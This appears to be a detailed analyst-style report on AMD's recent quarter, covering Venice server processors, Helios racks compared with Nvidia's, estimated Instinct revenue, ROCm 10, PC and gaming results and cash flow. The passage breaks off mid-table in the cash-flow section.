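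Venice, the sixth EPYC generation, uses AMD's Zen 6 core design and a 2-nanometer production process. AMD began to earn revenue from it in the third quarter and expected the first systems from server makers in the fourth. Cloud providers planned to install Venice in the fourth quarter and start renting it out in early 2027. Su said early demand was the strongest for any new EPYC generation, but gave no order figures.

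Server makers have committed to more than 240 platforms, or server designs, based on Venice. AMD says this is 20% more than for Turin, which implies about 200 Turin platforms. However, Futurum Group counted more than 230 fifth-generation (Turin) platforms already on the market in the second quarter. AMD may be comparing the two generations at the same stage of their launches. If so, Venice is ahead of Turin at that stage but only slightly above Turin's current total. The commitments are plans to offer servers, and customers may buy many or few of them.

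Helion is AMD's attempt to sell Venice by the rack. It is a reference design that server makers can use to build complete systems. An all-CPU Helion rack holds up to 144 Venice processors and has nearly 74,000 threads, or about 512 per processor. At two threads per sandbox, one rack could in principle host almost 37,000 agents, although limited memory might reduce that number.

AMD aims the all-CPU version of the rack at the largest cloud companies and claims that it offers the industry's highest agent density. Enterprises can choose a mixed version with Instinct accelerators, so that the agents and the model they call run in the same system. Su said that every major server maker plans to sell Helion, with the first systems due to ship in the fourth quarter.

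Wheatley reports that Meta was already running its first Helion racks in late October. Wheatley may have meant Helios, the accelerator rack, since Su listed Meta among the customers that had brought Helios racks online.

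## Instinct accelerators and Helios racks

AMD began shipping the MI455X accelerator in volume during the third quarter, and by November 3 five customers had started up their first Helios racks. Meta, one of the five, announced in late October that its racks were running (Dina, 2026, *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time*).

AMD announced in July that Helios was in full production and would start shipping by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). It kept to that schedule. The Next Web had earlier predicted only engineering samples in the second half of 2026, with mass production from the second quarter of 2027. The later statements from AMD and Meta are better evidence, although neither company said how many racks were running.

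### Why AMD moved from servers to racks

Companies used to build AI systems mainly from servers with eight accelerators each, which they joined into clusters over a network. Accelerators in the same server exchange data quickly, but traffic between servers is much slower. Helios extends the fast connections to 72 accelerators.

A current model with one trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 500 gigabytes (GB) if each parameter uses four bits. Two MI455X chips could hold it, since each has 432 GB of memory. But a company that serves thousands of users also needs memory for the working data from every conversation, and it spreads the arithmetic over many chips to answer quickly.

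Many large models also use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each piece of text through only a few of the model's parts. Operators place those parts on different accelerators, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. For two generations, only Nvidia's NVLink connections gave top performance on such models, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. The MI455X can exchange 3.6 terabytes (TB) per second with its neighbors, up from 1.08 TB per second for AMD's previous accelerator, the MI355X.

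### Inside a Helios rack

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X accelerators and one Venice processor. Six switch trays connect the accelerators.

The MI455X combines several smaller chips in one package. TSMC makes the eight compute chips on its 2-nanometer process. It uses its 3-nanometer process, N3, for the four chips beneath and beside them, which handle cache memory and connections. TSMC then joins the chips with a version of its CoWoS packaging, and StorageReview calls the result the largest chip ever built that way. The MI455X therefore depends on both TSMC services that J.P. Morgan's analysts expected to be in tight supply through 2027.

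Each package also contains twelve stacks of HBM4, the latest type of high-bandwidth memory. To generate text, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so read speed often limits how fast the model can answer. An MI455X can read 23.3 TB per second, compared with 8 TB for the MI355X. At full speed, it would read its entire memory in about 19 milliseconds, while the MI355X takes 36 milliseconds to read a memory one-third smaller.

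The Venice processors act as head nodes. AMD's reference design uses a 96-core version that runs at up to 5 gigahertz. Customers can fit any other Venice model, including the one with 256 cores.

Engineers call the network inside a rack "scale-up". Every accelerator in Helios has three links to each of twelve switch chips, so data passes through only one switch on the way to any other accelerator. The links run UALink over Ethernet. UALink is an open standard that lets accelerators read and write each other's memory. The switch chips are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which cloud companies already use in ordinary data center networks. If one of the twelve fails, AMD expects the rack to lose about 8% of its scale-up bandwidth and keep working.

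The "scale-out" network connects racks to each other. Each accelerator has its own three 800-gigabit network cards, and the traffic can bypass the host processor. AMD simulated a training run on 8,000 accelerators and estimated that the third card shortened it by about 13%.

A Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on the workload. Pumps push about 385 liters of coolant through it every minute, which removes roughly 89% of the heat before it reaches the room. The rack is 1.2 meters wide, twice the usual width. Customers therefore need a data center with suitable power, liquid cooling and floor space before they can use one, so a delay in preparing the building would also delay the rack.

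### Helios beside Nvidia's rack

Nvidia's current rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 accelerators. The table uses the specifications in AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* and on Nvidia's product page. AMD's technical blog lists the number of Venice processors and the amount of host memory in Helios, and StorageReview lists the host links and rack widths. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and "dense" means that the chip doesn't skip any calculations.

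| Per rack | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| Host processors | 18 Venice | 36 Vera |
| Accelerator memory | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Speed of that memory | about 1,680 TB per second | 1,400 TB per second |
| Peak 4-bit computing, dense | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
| Peak 8-bit computing, dense | 1.4 exaflops | 1.3 exaflops |
| Network within the rack | 260 TB per second | 216 TB per second |
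| Network between racks | 43 TB per second | 32 TB per second |
| Host processor memory | up to 36 TB | up to 54 TB |
| Link from host to accelerators | 256 GB per second for each accelerator | 1,800 GB per second for each pair |
| Width | double | single |

AMD says Helios has 15% more computing power, 50% more memory and 50% more bandwidth between racks than Nvidia's rack, according to ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026*. The memory claim matches the two racks' specifications. The computing claim holds for dense arithmetic, but Nvidia's rack is ahead if judged by the 3.6 exaflops Nvidia quotes for inference, which assumes some calculations are skipped. AMD's bandwidth lead falls to about a third using Nvidia's total for the network between racks, though that total may include links to the ordinary data center network that AMD counts separately.

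Some of AMD's advantages have grown because Nvidia's specifications have fallen. In January Nvidia gave its rack's memory speed as 1,600 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware. In July StorageReview listed 260 TB per second for the network inside each company's rack. Nvidia now quotes 1,400 TB per second for memory and 216 TB per second for the network, which puts AMD's Helios rack about 20% ahead on each. On the November call Su also described a larger lead in these two areas.

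Nvidia's link between host processor and accelerator is much faster than AMD's. Nvidia's accelerators can also load data from storage without going through the host, which AMD's cannot do. That would help customers who stream a lot of data from disk.

Nvidia's accelerators may also use less power. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin accelerators in a 100-megawatt data center, or 2.5 kilowatts each. A Helios rack uses 3.1 to 3.4 kilowatts per accelerator, not counting the rest of the building. Nvidia's figure assumes its own data center design and power management, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But a customer with a fixed supply of electricity would have to weigh AMD's 15% lead in peak computing against the possibility of installing fewer accelerators.

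### Performance claims

Specifications give theoretical maximums, and the published performance figures come from the manufacturers. In *AAI 2026* (2026), the release for its July launch, AMD claims "up to 30% more tokens per dollar" than the leading competitor. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. According to a footnote, AMD estimated this figure for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, using projected hourly prices for both racks.

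In AMD's tests on the same model, Helios produced 10% to 15% more tokens per second per accelerator compared with Nvidia's published results. If the two claims refer to similar conditions, roughly half of the 30% advantage comes from an assumption that an hour on an AMD accelerator will cost about 12% to 15% less.

AMD also claims that the MI455X produces 34 times as many tokens as the MI355X on another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Faster hardware alone can't explain the result, because peak 4-bit computing speed rose only fourfold between the two chips and memory speed less than threefold. AMD compared them at set response speeds, including fast ones at which the older chip may produce very few tokens, and this may partly explain the result.

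StorageReview reports that the MI455X sustained about 20 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, half its theoretical peak, in a test that AMD ran with the most favorable size of calculation. The result shows that the chip works at high speed, but not that it beats Nvidia's Rubin. The two companies' 4-bit formats scale numbers differently, and a fair comparison would measure tokens per second at equal accuracy.

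No independent laboratory appears to have published such a benchmark by early December 2026. Nvidia's main performance claims compare Vera Rubin with Nvidia's previous generation rather than with Helios. The specifications suggest that Helios is competitive, but AMD's claim of lower costs remains unproven.

### How a rack becomes AMD revenue

AMD's website describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product for sale", and other companies build the racks. In July, AMD named Bull, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro as system makers and Sanmina and Wiwynn as infrastructure partners. Su added Dell to the list in November.

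A rack reaches a customer in roughly these stages:

1. AMD has TSMC make the chips and buys the high-bandwidth memory that goes into each accelerator.
2. AMD supplies accelerators, Venice processors and network chips for the rack.
3. The builder adds parts from other companies, such as Broadcom's switch chips, power supplies and cooling equipment, then assembles and tests the rack.
4. The customer installs the rack, connects it to power and coolant, and starts running models.

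Under US accounting rules, a company generally books a sale when control of the product passes to the buyer. If AMD sells chips to a rack builder, it can book the revenue when the builder takes control of them, weeks or months before anyone switches the rack on. If it instead sells a finished rack to a cloud company, it books the sale later but records a larger amount, because the price includes other companies' parts. AMD describes Helios as a reference design, which suggests that it sells chips to rack builders, although individual contracts may differ.

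The distinction affects AMD's gross margin. The example below uses invented prices and AMD's actual company-wide margin of 56%, and it assumes AMD resells other companies' parts at cost.

| Per rack, $ million | AMD sells only its own chips | AMD sells the whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| Cost of AMD's chips | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Cost of other companies' parts | – | 1.50 |
| Gross profit | 1.96 | 1.96 |
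| Gross margin | 56% | 39% |

AMD earns the same profit whether or not it sells the whole rack, but the margin is 17 points lower when it does. A fall in gross margin caused by rack sales is therefore less worrying than one caused by price cuts.

Accelerators can lower AMD's margin even if it sells only its own chips. Each MI455X needs 50% more high-bandwidth memory than the MI355X, and AMD buys that memory from other companies. 东方财富网's summary of the call lists rising memory costs as a pressure on profit. New products also tend to cost more to make at first, while factories are still reducing the share of faulty chips.

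AMD's forecast gives some indication of how large these effects are. AMD expects a gross margin of about 55% on fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $9.35 billion of gross profit. That is roughly $1.9 billion more gross profit than in the third quarter, on $3.6 billion more revenue. The extra revenue would therefore have a gross margin of about 52%, or between 49% and 54% allowing for rounding in the forecast. That margin would probably be much lower if AMD were selling mostly complete racks with other companies' parts included at cost. Rising server processor sales may hide some of the effect, but 52% fits better with AMD selling mainly its own chips.

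### Who runs Helios

On the call, Su named the five customers that AMD lists in its announcements: Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. She said they were running their latest models and workloads on the racks. The table compares what each customer had planned with what it had reached by early December 2026, as far as the companies had announced it.

| Customer | Announced plan | Progress |
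|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X accelerators in Helios racks | First racks running |
| Meta | Use at gigawatt scale, after testing that had begun by July | First racks running by late October |
| Microsoft | Inference for its own AI services and for Azure cloud customers | First racks running |
| OpenAI | First gigawatt to begin in the second half of 2026, with faster growth in 2027 | First racks running |
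| Oracle | An initial 50,000 MI450-series accelerators from the third quarter of 2026, with more from 2027 | First racks running in Oracle's cloud |

OpenAI's start fit earlier plans. Su had said in November 2025 that deployment of OpenAI's first gigawatt would begin in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. By July, OpenAI expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter. Oracle and AMD announced their plan in October 2025, and its first 50,000 accelerators would fill about 700 racks.

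Microsoft joined the list in July, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed that Azure would install Helios, according to 钟 (*AMD Helios机架级AI系统正式发布*, 2026). Singal (*Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet*, 2026) treated that early commitment as part of AMD's effort to become a credible alternative to Nvidia.

A customer could run its latest model on a handful of Helios racks and still have almost all of its planned deployment ahead of it. One gigawatt would power about 4,100 to 4,400 racks, or around 300,000 accelerators, if all the electricity went to the racks. On the same basis, Anthropic's maximum of 2 gigawatts would power more than 8,000 racks. The actual numbers would be smaller, because cooling and other equipment also need power.

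The first racks show that the hardware works and can run the customer's models. With thousands of racks, the difficulties shift to getting enough parts, preparing buildings and dealing with equipment failures. AMD designed Helios so that technicians can replace a tray while the rest of the rack keeps running, but only long use at scale will show how often they need to.

The system makers were at an earlier stage than the five lead customers. Su expected HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others to begin shipping during the fourth quarter. HPE's version uses a switch from its Juniper networking business, designed with Broadcom. On December 2, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described HPE's shipments as planned. Smaller cloud companies and enterprises, which are more likely to buy from these suppliers, were therefore probably still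 waiting for their racks.

An analyst on the November call referred to roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027, Kovar reported. That would be at most about 13,000 racks. Su did not dispute the 3-gigawatt figure and said AMD had planned the sites with its customers and knew which data centers the accelerators would go to, but the customers still have to finance and finish the buildings. Some of them have share warrants or investment deals with AMD, which give them reasons to buy beyond the quality of the product.

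### How much revenue Instinct brought in

AMD reported record Instinct revenue for the third quarter but didn't give an amount. Its other statements imply a range if the Data Center segment is treated as two businesses, accelerators and server processors.

AMD expects accelerator revenue to overtake server processor revenue only in the fourth quarter, so accelerators brought in at most about $4.3 billion in the third quarter, half of the Data Center segment's $8.546 billion.

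The forecast also implies a lower limit on third-quarter accelerator revenue. Its $17 billion midpoint is $3,623 million above AMD's third-quarter revenue. If every other business stays level, accelerators can overtake servers only if they trailed by less than that amount in the third quarter. A gap of exactly $3,623 million would split their combined revenue of $8,546 million into about $6,085 million for servers and $2,461 million for accelerators, so accelerators must have brought in at least about $2.5 billion.

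That minimum changes with the assumptions:

- If server revenue rises by $500 million in the fourth quarter, accelerators must have started from at least $3.0 billion.
- If revenue outside the Data Center segment falls by $500 million, with servers level, the minimum is about $2.2 billion.
- If total revenue reaches the top of the forecast range, about $17.5 billion, the minimum is also about $2.2 billion.

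Server revenue is likely to rise, since new Venice processors are on sale and demand exceeds supply. Third-quarter accelerator revenue was therefore probably between $3 billion and $4.3 billion. This range is an estimate, not an AMD figure, and it depends on the company's fourth-quarter forecast being roughly right.

### Older accelerators and China

Most of that revenue probably came from the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X. The series already led Data Center growth in the third quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift.

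*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. If accelerator revenue was $3 billion, AMD would have had to sell the equivalent of 270 to 300 racks by September 26 for Helios to supply half of it, or more if AMD received only part of the price. That many is possible, since AMD may record chip sales well before customers start up the racks, but it would be a lot for a product that had just begun to ship.

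The new series still had some effect. AMD attributed the segment's growth partly to the launch of the MI450 series, Blackwood reported.

It is unclear whether the total included any sales to China. There were none in the third quarter of 2025, so any Chinese revenue in 2026 would have raised the growth rate. Su credited the record to AI labs and cloud companies using Instinct more widely for inference and training, and did not mention China in that explanation.

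### The scale of Nvidia's business

AMD's accelerator business remains far smaller than Nvidia's. Nvidia reported $51.2 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025. A year later, AMD's entire Data Center segment brought in one-sixth of that amount, and its accelerators brought in at most about one-twelfth. Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment, but excluding it would not change the comparison much.

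Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a data center with 27,500 Rubin accelerators, enough to fill about 380 Nvidia racks. AMD's gigawatt agreements call for larger deployments, but AMD's difficulty is producing and installing the equipment fast enough. Nvidia's rack is also in full production.

### ROCm 10

AMD released ROCm 10, a new version of its software for accelerators, during the quarter. Developers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, and ROCm translates the model's operations into instructions for AMD's chips. It also includes libraries of ready-made code for common calculations and for moving data between accelerators. Poorly tuned software can leave a fast chip idle much of the time.

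Many AI developers have built their tools around Nvidia's software, so moving to AMD takes engineering time. ROCm 10 addresses this partly through ROCm.AI, which uses AI agents to tune programs. The agents measure how a workload runs, find what slows it down, make changes and check the results. Su said this reduces weeks of engineering to hours. AMD claimed in July that ROCm.AI made inference 3.3 times as fast on average as ROCm 7 on the same hardware, and training 2.4 times as fast.

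ROCm 10 also starts very large clusters faster and helps long-running jobs recover better from faults. Both changes matter more as customers move from a few racks to thousands, since a training run that lasts weeks will almost certainly have some hardware failures.

In one example of how much easier the move has become, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to get the company's latest model running on MI355X racks over a weekend, and Su said its performance was strong. Anthropic has a large agreement with AMD and unusually skilled engineers, so this is weak evidence about the average customer. StorageReview considers ROCm good enough for AI labs and large cloud companies, which can fix problems themselves, but expects enterprises that want a finished product to stay with Nvidia.

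### Taalas and World Labs

AMD also announced two acquisitions in the quarter and expects to complete both by the end of 2026. One of the companies, Taalas, designs specialized chips for fast, efficient inference. AMD plans to use its technology in products for customers who need answers with very little delay, where a general-purpose accelerator may not be the best choice. Nvidia already offers separate Groq racks to speed up inference alongside Vera Rubin. AMD has been working with the chip company Cerebras on a similar combination with Helios, and acquiring Taalas would give AMD a design of its own.

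World Labs develops models that represent physical space, which could be useful for robots and simulations. Its chief executive, Fei-Fei Li, will become AMD's chief scientist and lead AMD's research on models. AMD expects her team to help it anticipate what future models will need from its hardware. Their work could influence chips several years from now, since AMD has already planned its accelerators for 2027 and 2028.

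## PC and gaming chips

Revenue in AMD's Client and Gaming segment fell 8% from a year earlier, to $3.722 billion. PC chip revenue rose 7% to $2.949 billion, but gaming chip revenue fell 40% to $773 million. AMD sells processors for PCs, consoles and graphics cards, all of which have become more expensive because AI data centers buy so many memory chips.

The table goes back one more year. Its 2024 figures come from the growth rates AMD reported a year ago, and the 2025 split comes from the latest growth rates.

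| Third-quarter revenue, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC chips | about 1,880 | about 2,750 | 2,949 |
| Gaming chips | about 460 | about 1,300 | 773 |
| Segment | about 2,340 | 4,048 | 3,722 |

Revenue from gaming chips fell 40% from a year earlier, or about $525 million, while revenue from PC chips rose about $200 million. The gaming decline was steep partly because revenue had grown 181% the year before. Gaming revenue was still about two-thirds higher than in the third quarter of 2024.

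Most of the gaming decline happened before the third quarter. Gaming revenue was $779 million in the second quarter, almost the same as in the third. PC chip revenue fell about 4% from roughly $3,060 million in the second quarter, so the more recent decline is in PCs.

### Laptop chips and business PCs

AMD said the growth in PC chips came mainly from Ryzen processors for laptops and mini PCs, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). Desktop processors, which had been the strongest part of the business a year earlier, did not contribute to the gain. At the time, Su said desktop sales had reached an all-time high, led by the Ryzen 9000 series, according to CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*.

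Memory prices probably explain part of this change. People who build their own desktops buy memory separately at retail prices, so they notice an increase immediately. Large laptop makers buy memory in bulk, often under contracts, and can spread the cost across their product range.

Supply may have mattered too. Ryzen 9000 desktop processors and many Turin server processors use the same type of core chip, and AMD earns more from it in a server. Server demand exceeded supply, so AMD had a reason to favor servers, but it is unclear whether it held back desktop chips. Su's explanation was weaker consumer demand.

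AMD also hopes to sell more processors for business PCs. Companies usually replace computers on a schedule, and a higher price matters less to them because a computer costs little compared with an employee's salary. AMD was already growing in this market in the third quarter of 2025, when sales to end users of business PCs with its processors rose more than 30%, according to Constellation Research.

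### How memory prices reach PC buyers

PCs use two kinds of memory chip, DRAM for the data a program is working on and flash for storage. The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators is also a form of DRAM, and the same few manufacturers make both. When they give more of their production lines to data center customers, they have less capacity for PCs.

One MI455X accelerator has as much memory as 27 laptops with 16 GB each. A fully equipped Helios rack, including the memory for its host processors, can have about as much as 4,200 such laptops. High-bandwidth memory also takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so the effect on PC supply is larger than these comparisons suggest.

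Higher memory prices affect cheap PCs most. Suppose the maker of a $700 laptop pays $90 for memory and storage, and the price of those parts doubles. If the maker and the shop together add 20% to the extra cost, the laptop's price goes up by $108, or about 15%. The same increase would add only 6% to the price of an $1,800 laptop. (These prices are invented.)

A PC maker can avoid some of the increase by fitting less memory, accepting a smaller profit or choosing a cheaper processor. AMD gains nothing from higher memory prices, but it loses revenue if the maker picks a cheaper Ryzen chip and loses the whole sale if the customer keeps an old computer.

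Su said on the November call that consumers were likely to be more sensitive than businesses to these increases. Intel does not expect the shortage to ease in 2027, and SK Hynix, one of the largest memory manufacturers, expects it to continue until 2030, TechSpot reported.

### Sell-in and sell-through

AMD sells most of its PC processors to computer makers, distributors and shops, and it books revenue on these sales, called sell-in. Sell-in can differ for months from sell-through, the sales to final users, because computer makers and shops keep stocks of chips and finished PCs.

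For example, suppose AMD ships 100 processors in a quarter but users buy only 80 PCs containing them. AMD records revenue from all 100, and 20 remain in stock between AMD and the user. If users buy 80 PCs again in the next quarter, PC makers need only 60 new processors. AMD's sales would fall by 40% even though user demand had not changed.

Something similar happened to AMD in the third quarter of 2022, when its PC chip revenue fell 40% from a year earlier as the PC market weakened and computer makers ran down their inventories.

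Sell-through slowed late in the third quarter of 2026, and Su said AMD was holding sell-in to the same level to keep inventories healthy, Kovar reported. AMD gives up some revenue this way to avoid a sharper drop later. Customers with large inventories may ask for discounts or stop ordering older chips when a new generation approaches. TechSpot expects Zen 6 consumer processors in 2027.

PC chip revenue fell 4% from the second quarter, which is consistent with Su's account because PC sales normally rise in the third. The fall does not prove that inventories are healthy. Only AMD and its customers can see how many processors and PCs remain unsold, and the slowdown Su described had begun only weeks before she spoke.

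### The PC market in 2026 and 2027

Independent estimates agree that PC shipments fell by more than 20% in the third quarter. The research firm IDC counted 62.7 million, down from 78.5 million a year earlier (Silva, 2026, *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*). *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a second estimate, and *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (IANS, 2026) gives a third.

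| Count | Shipments (million) | Change on the year | Change from the second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 62.7 | −20.1% | −9.1% |
| Reported by EconoTimes | 57 | −21% | −13.8% |
| Reported by IANS | 55.4 | −22.4% | – |

The totals differ by more than 7 million, probably because research firms count different machines as PCs. IDC had never recorded a worse third-quarter decline, according to Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026), which quotes a PCMag report. Lenovo, Dell and HP each shipped over 20% fewer PCs.

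Some of this drop came from earlier buying. PC makers and sellers built up stock in the first half of the year before expected price rises, and the usual third-quarter increase then did not come, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). User demand therefore probably fell by less than 20%. IDC's forecast of an 11.3% decline for all of 2026 is a better guide to demand because it includes both the early buying and the slump that followed.

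AMD's PC chip revenue rose 7% while PC shipments fell 20%, according to IDC. If AMD's unit sales had fallen as fast as the market, its average revenue per chip would have risen by about a third. If its unit sales had stayed level, its market share would have grown by a quarter, for instance from 20% to 25%. Lilly reported that Intel gained ground in desktop processors in the same quarter, which makes such a large gain in AMD's share less likely. AMD therefore probably earned more per chip, by raising prices or selling more expensive models.

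The comparison is rough because AMD ships a processor weeks or months before the finished PC leaves the factory. Some PCs with AMD's third-quarter chips will be counted in the fourth quarter.

AMD is planning for PC shipments to fall by at least another 10% in 2027. *AMD plans for a weaker PC market in 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) describes this as preparation for another difficult year. If IDC is right about 2026 and shipments fall by 10% in 2027, the market will be about 20% smaller than in 2025.

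AMD's assumption covers PC shipments by all manufacturers, and AMD expects its own business to do better. If it also sold 10% fewer processors, it would need about 11% more revenue per processor to keep PC chip revenue level. Selling more to businesses would help, since their PCs tend to use more expensive processors than budget consumer models.

Su had sounded more hopeful in August, when she said that prices had weighed on consumer demand but that she was optimistic about the PC business (Roach, 2026, *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year, but gaming revenue plunged*). AMD may have deliberately chosen a cautious assumption, because ordering too many chips would leave it with unsold stock. But IDC also warned in October that the outlook could get worse over the next few quarters before improving (Washenko, 2026, *IDC*), and later that month Intel blamed a PC slowdown for its own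 weak forecast.

### Semi-custom chips and the console cycle

AMD attributed the fall in gaming revenue to lower sales of both semi-custom chips and graphics products, 凤凰网 reported. Semi-custom chips combine AMD's existing processor cores and graphics technology with features the customer requests. Sony's PlayStation 5 and Microsoft's Xbox Series X and Series S use them. TechSpot also counts the chips in handheld gaming PCs, such as Valve's Steam Deck, as semi-custom.

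A console maker usually keeps the same basic design for about seven years so that game developers can write for one set of hardware. A single design contract therefore brings AMD years of orders. But AMD can't easily sell the chips to anyone else, so AMD's orders fall when fewer people buy the console.

The current consoles went on sale in November 2020, seven years after the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One. After six years, many of the people who wanted one already have it. Sony sold 1.6 million PlayStation 5 consoles between April and June 2026, 36% fewer than a year earlier, according to 3DM's *营收115亿创纪录但AMD游戏业务却惨跌31% 主因是XBOX和PS主机卖不动* (2026). Microsoft's Xbox hardware revenue fell 29% in the same period, which the company attributed to selling fewer consoles.

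Memory costs have made this late stage of the console cycle worse. In earlier generations, manufacturers often cut prices as parts became cheaper, which attracted buyers who had been waiting. This time, console prices have risen sharply over the past year, TechSpot reported.

Gaming revenue also didn't rise before Christmas as it usually does. Console makers tend to order more chips in the middle of the year to build stock for the holidays. In 2025 AMD's gaming revenue rose by about 15% between the second and third quarters, but in 2026 it fell slightly. Sony and Microsoft may have expected a weak holiday season, or may already have had enough chips and consoles in stock. Gaming revenue also includes graphics cards, so on its own it doesn't show how much console orders changed.

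New devices have not made up for the drop in AMD's gaming revenue. Valve's Steam Machine, a small gaming PC for the living room, was already adding to AMD's revenue in the second quarter, according to PCWPlus' *Az AMD gamingből jövő bevétele hatalmasat zuhant, de nem hiányzunk nekik*. Gaming revenue still fell 31% that quarter. 3DM expects a recovery to depend on the next generation of consoles or a general improvement in demand for games.

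### Radeon graphics cards

AMD's graphics business weakened between the second and third quarters. In August, AMD attributed the fall in gaming revenue mainly to semi-custom chips, and PCWPlus reported that a new card, the Radeon RX 9070 GRE, was contributing to sales. In November, AMD also named graphics as a cause of the decline.

A graphics card has its own memory, separate from the PC's, which stores the images and textures a game needs. Card makers buy the graphics chip from AMD and mount it on a board with memory, power circuits and a cooler. When memory becomes more expensive, the card costs more to build even if AMD charges the same for its chip. The shortage can raise the cost of an upgrade further if the buyer also needs new memory for the rest of the PC.

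AMD launched an entry-level graphics card, the RX 9050, in July with 8 GB of memory, and 3DM reported that there was also a 4 GB version. Four gigabytes is very little for a new gaming card, since many recent games need more to run well at high settings. High memory prices are a likely reason for the smaller version, because less memory can keep a card affordable, though AMD may also have wanted a card for undemanding games.

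A memory shortage can also limit the supply of cards, because card makers can't finish their boards without memory, however many graphics chips they have. TechSpot reported in early November that some board makers were running out of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 50 chips and that distributors were promoting the much older RTX 3060 instead. AMD's graphics revenue fell even though a shortage of Nvidia cards would normally help Radeon sales, so either high prices were keeping buyers away or AMD's partners had supply problems of their own.

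Su's description of AMD as a "data center first company" angered some PC gamers, who took it as a sign that AMD was abandoning them, according to TechRadar's *AMD was a lot of people's last hope*. Her description matches where AMD now earns its money, but it is weak evidence of how many Radeon cards the company plans to make. Gamers' complaints are also weak evidence of future sales.

### Why profit fell almost as much as revenue

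The segment's operating income fell by $294 million from a year earlier and its revenue fell by $326 million, or about 90 cents of lost operating income for every dollar of lost revenue. The table also includes the second quarter of 2026, with revenue calculated from the 3% fall that Blackwood reports.

| Client and Gaming, $ million | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
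|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,048 | about 3,840 | 3,722 |
| Total costs | 3,181 | about 3,260 | 3,149 |
| Operating income | 867 | 582 | 573 |
| Operating margin | 21% | 15% | 15% |

The segment's costs fell by only $32 million, or 1%, even though selling fewer chips should also reduce the cost of making them. If costs had fallen in proportion to revenue, the margin would have stayed at 21% and operating income would have been about $797 million.

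By the second quarter, operating income was already $285 million lower than in the third quarter of 2025, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. Revenue was only about $210 million lower, so costs must have risen, and lost sales can't fully explain the drop in profit.

The causes that AMD and outside writers gave mostly concern sales: fewer semi-custom and graphics chips, an aging console generation and expensive memory. If gross margins were 35% on gaming chips and 45% on PC chips, the lost gaming revenue would have reduced gross profit by about $185 million, and the extra PC revenue would have added $90 million. The net reduction of about $95 million would account for roughly a third of the fall in operating income. With a 50% margin on both, the reduction would be about $165 million, or just over half of the fall.

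Higher operating expenses could explain much of the rest. AMD's total adjusted operating expenses rose by about $800 million over the year. If a quarter of that increase was in Client and Gaming, which brings in 28% of revenue, it would have lowered the segment's profit by about $200 million. AMD still has to pay for new Ryzen and Radeon designs when current sales are weak. But it may have spent most of the increase on data center products, in which case expenses explain less.

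The other possibility is that AMD earned a lower gross margin on the chips it sold. Desktop processors often have higher margins than laptop processors, so the shift toward laptops may have reduced the average. AMD may also have paid more for manufacturing, or given card makers discounts to offset the price of memory. Higher revenue per PC chip would normally raise the margin, unless the more expensive models also cost more to make.

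The operating margin did not fall further in the third quarter. Revenue fell by about $115 million from the second quarter and operating income by only $9 million, which kept the margin at about 15%.

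## Cash flow, inventory and deals with customers

AMD reported free cash flow of $554 million for the third quarter, about 4% of revenue. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment. It fell by almost two-thirds from a year earlier, Dina reported, while adjusted net income rose 77%.

AMD called its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2025, about $1.5 billion, a record. Operating cash flow from continuing businesses has since fallen from $1,788 million to $1,202 million, according to Pawar. Some reports give a higher 2025 operating cash flow of $2,159 million, which includes the ZT manufacturing business that AMD was about to sell.

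Capital spending, calculated as operating cash flow minus free cash flow, was $648 million, up from roughly $250 million a year earlier. That increase accounts for about 40% of the $1 billion fall in free cash flow, and weaker operating cash flow accounts for the other 60%.

### From net income to free cash flow

In the third quarter of 2025, AMD's operating cash flow was 1.4 times its net income of $1,243 million (AMD, 2025). A year later, it was half of net income. The two measures differ because AMD books a sale when it delivers the chips, even if the customer pays later. It also counts the cost of making a chip only when it sells the chip, often months after paying to make it.

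The table compares the first and third quarters of 2026. The first-quarter figures come from the cash-flow statement in AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026). For the third quarter, net income, the warrant charge, operating cash flow and free cash flow are reported figures. The lines marked "about" are estimates.

| $ million | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 1,383 | 2,428 |
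| Stock pay, write-down of acquired technology and similar costs | +1,038 | about +1,090 |
| Depreciation | +206 | about +200 |
| Change in the value of customer warrants | – | +1,097 |
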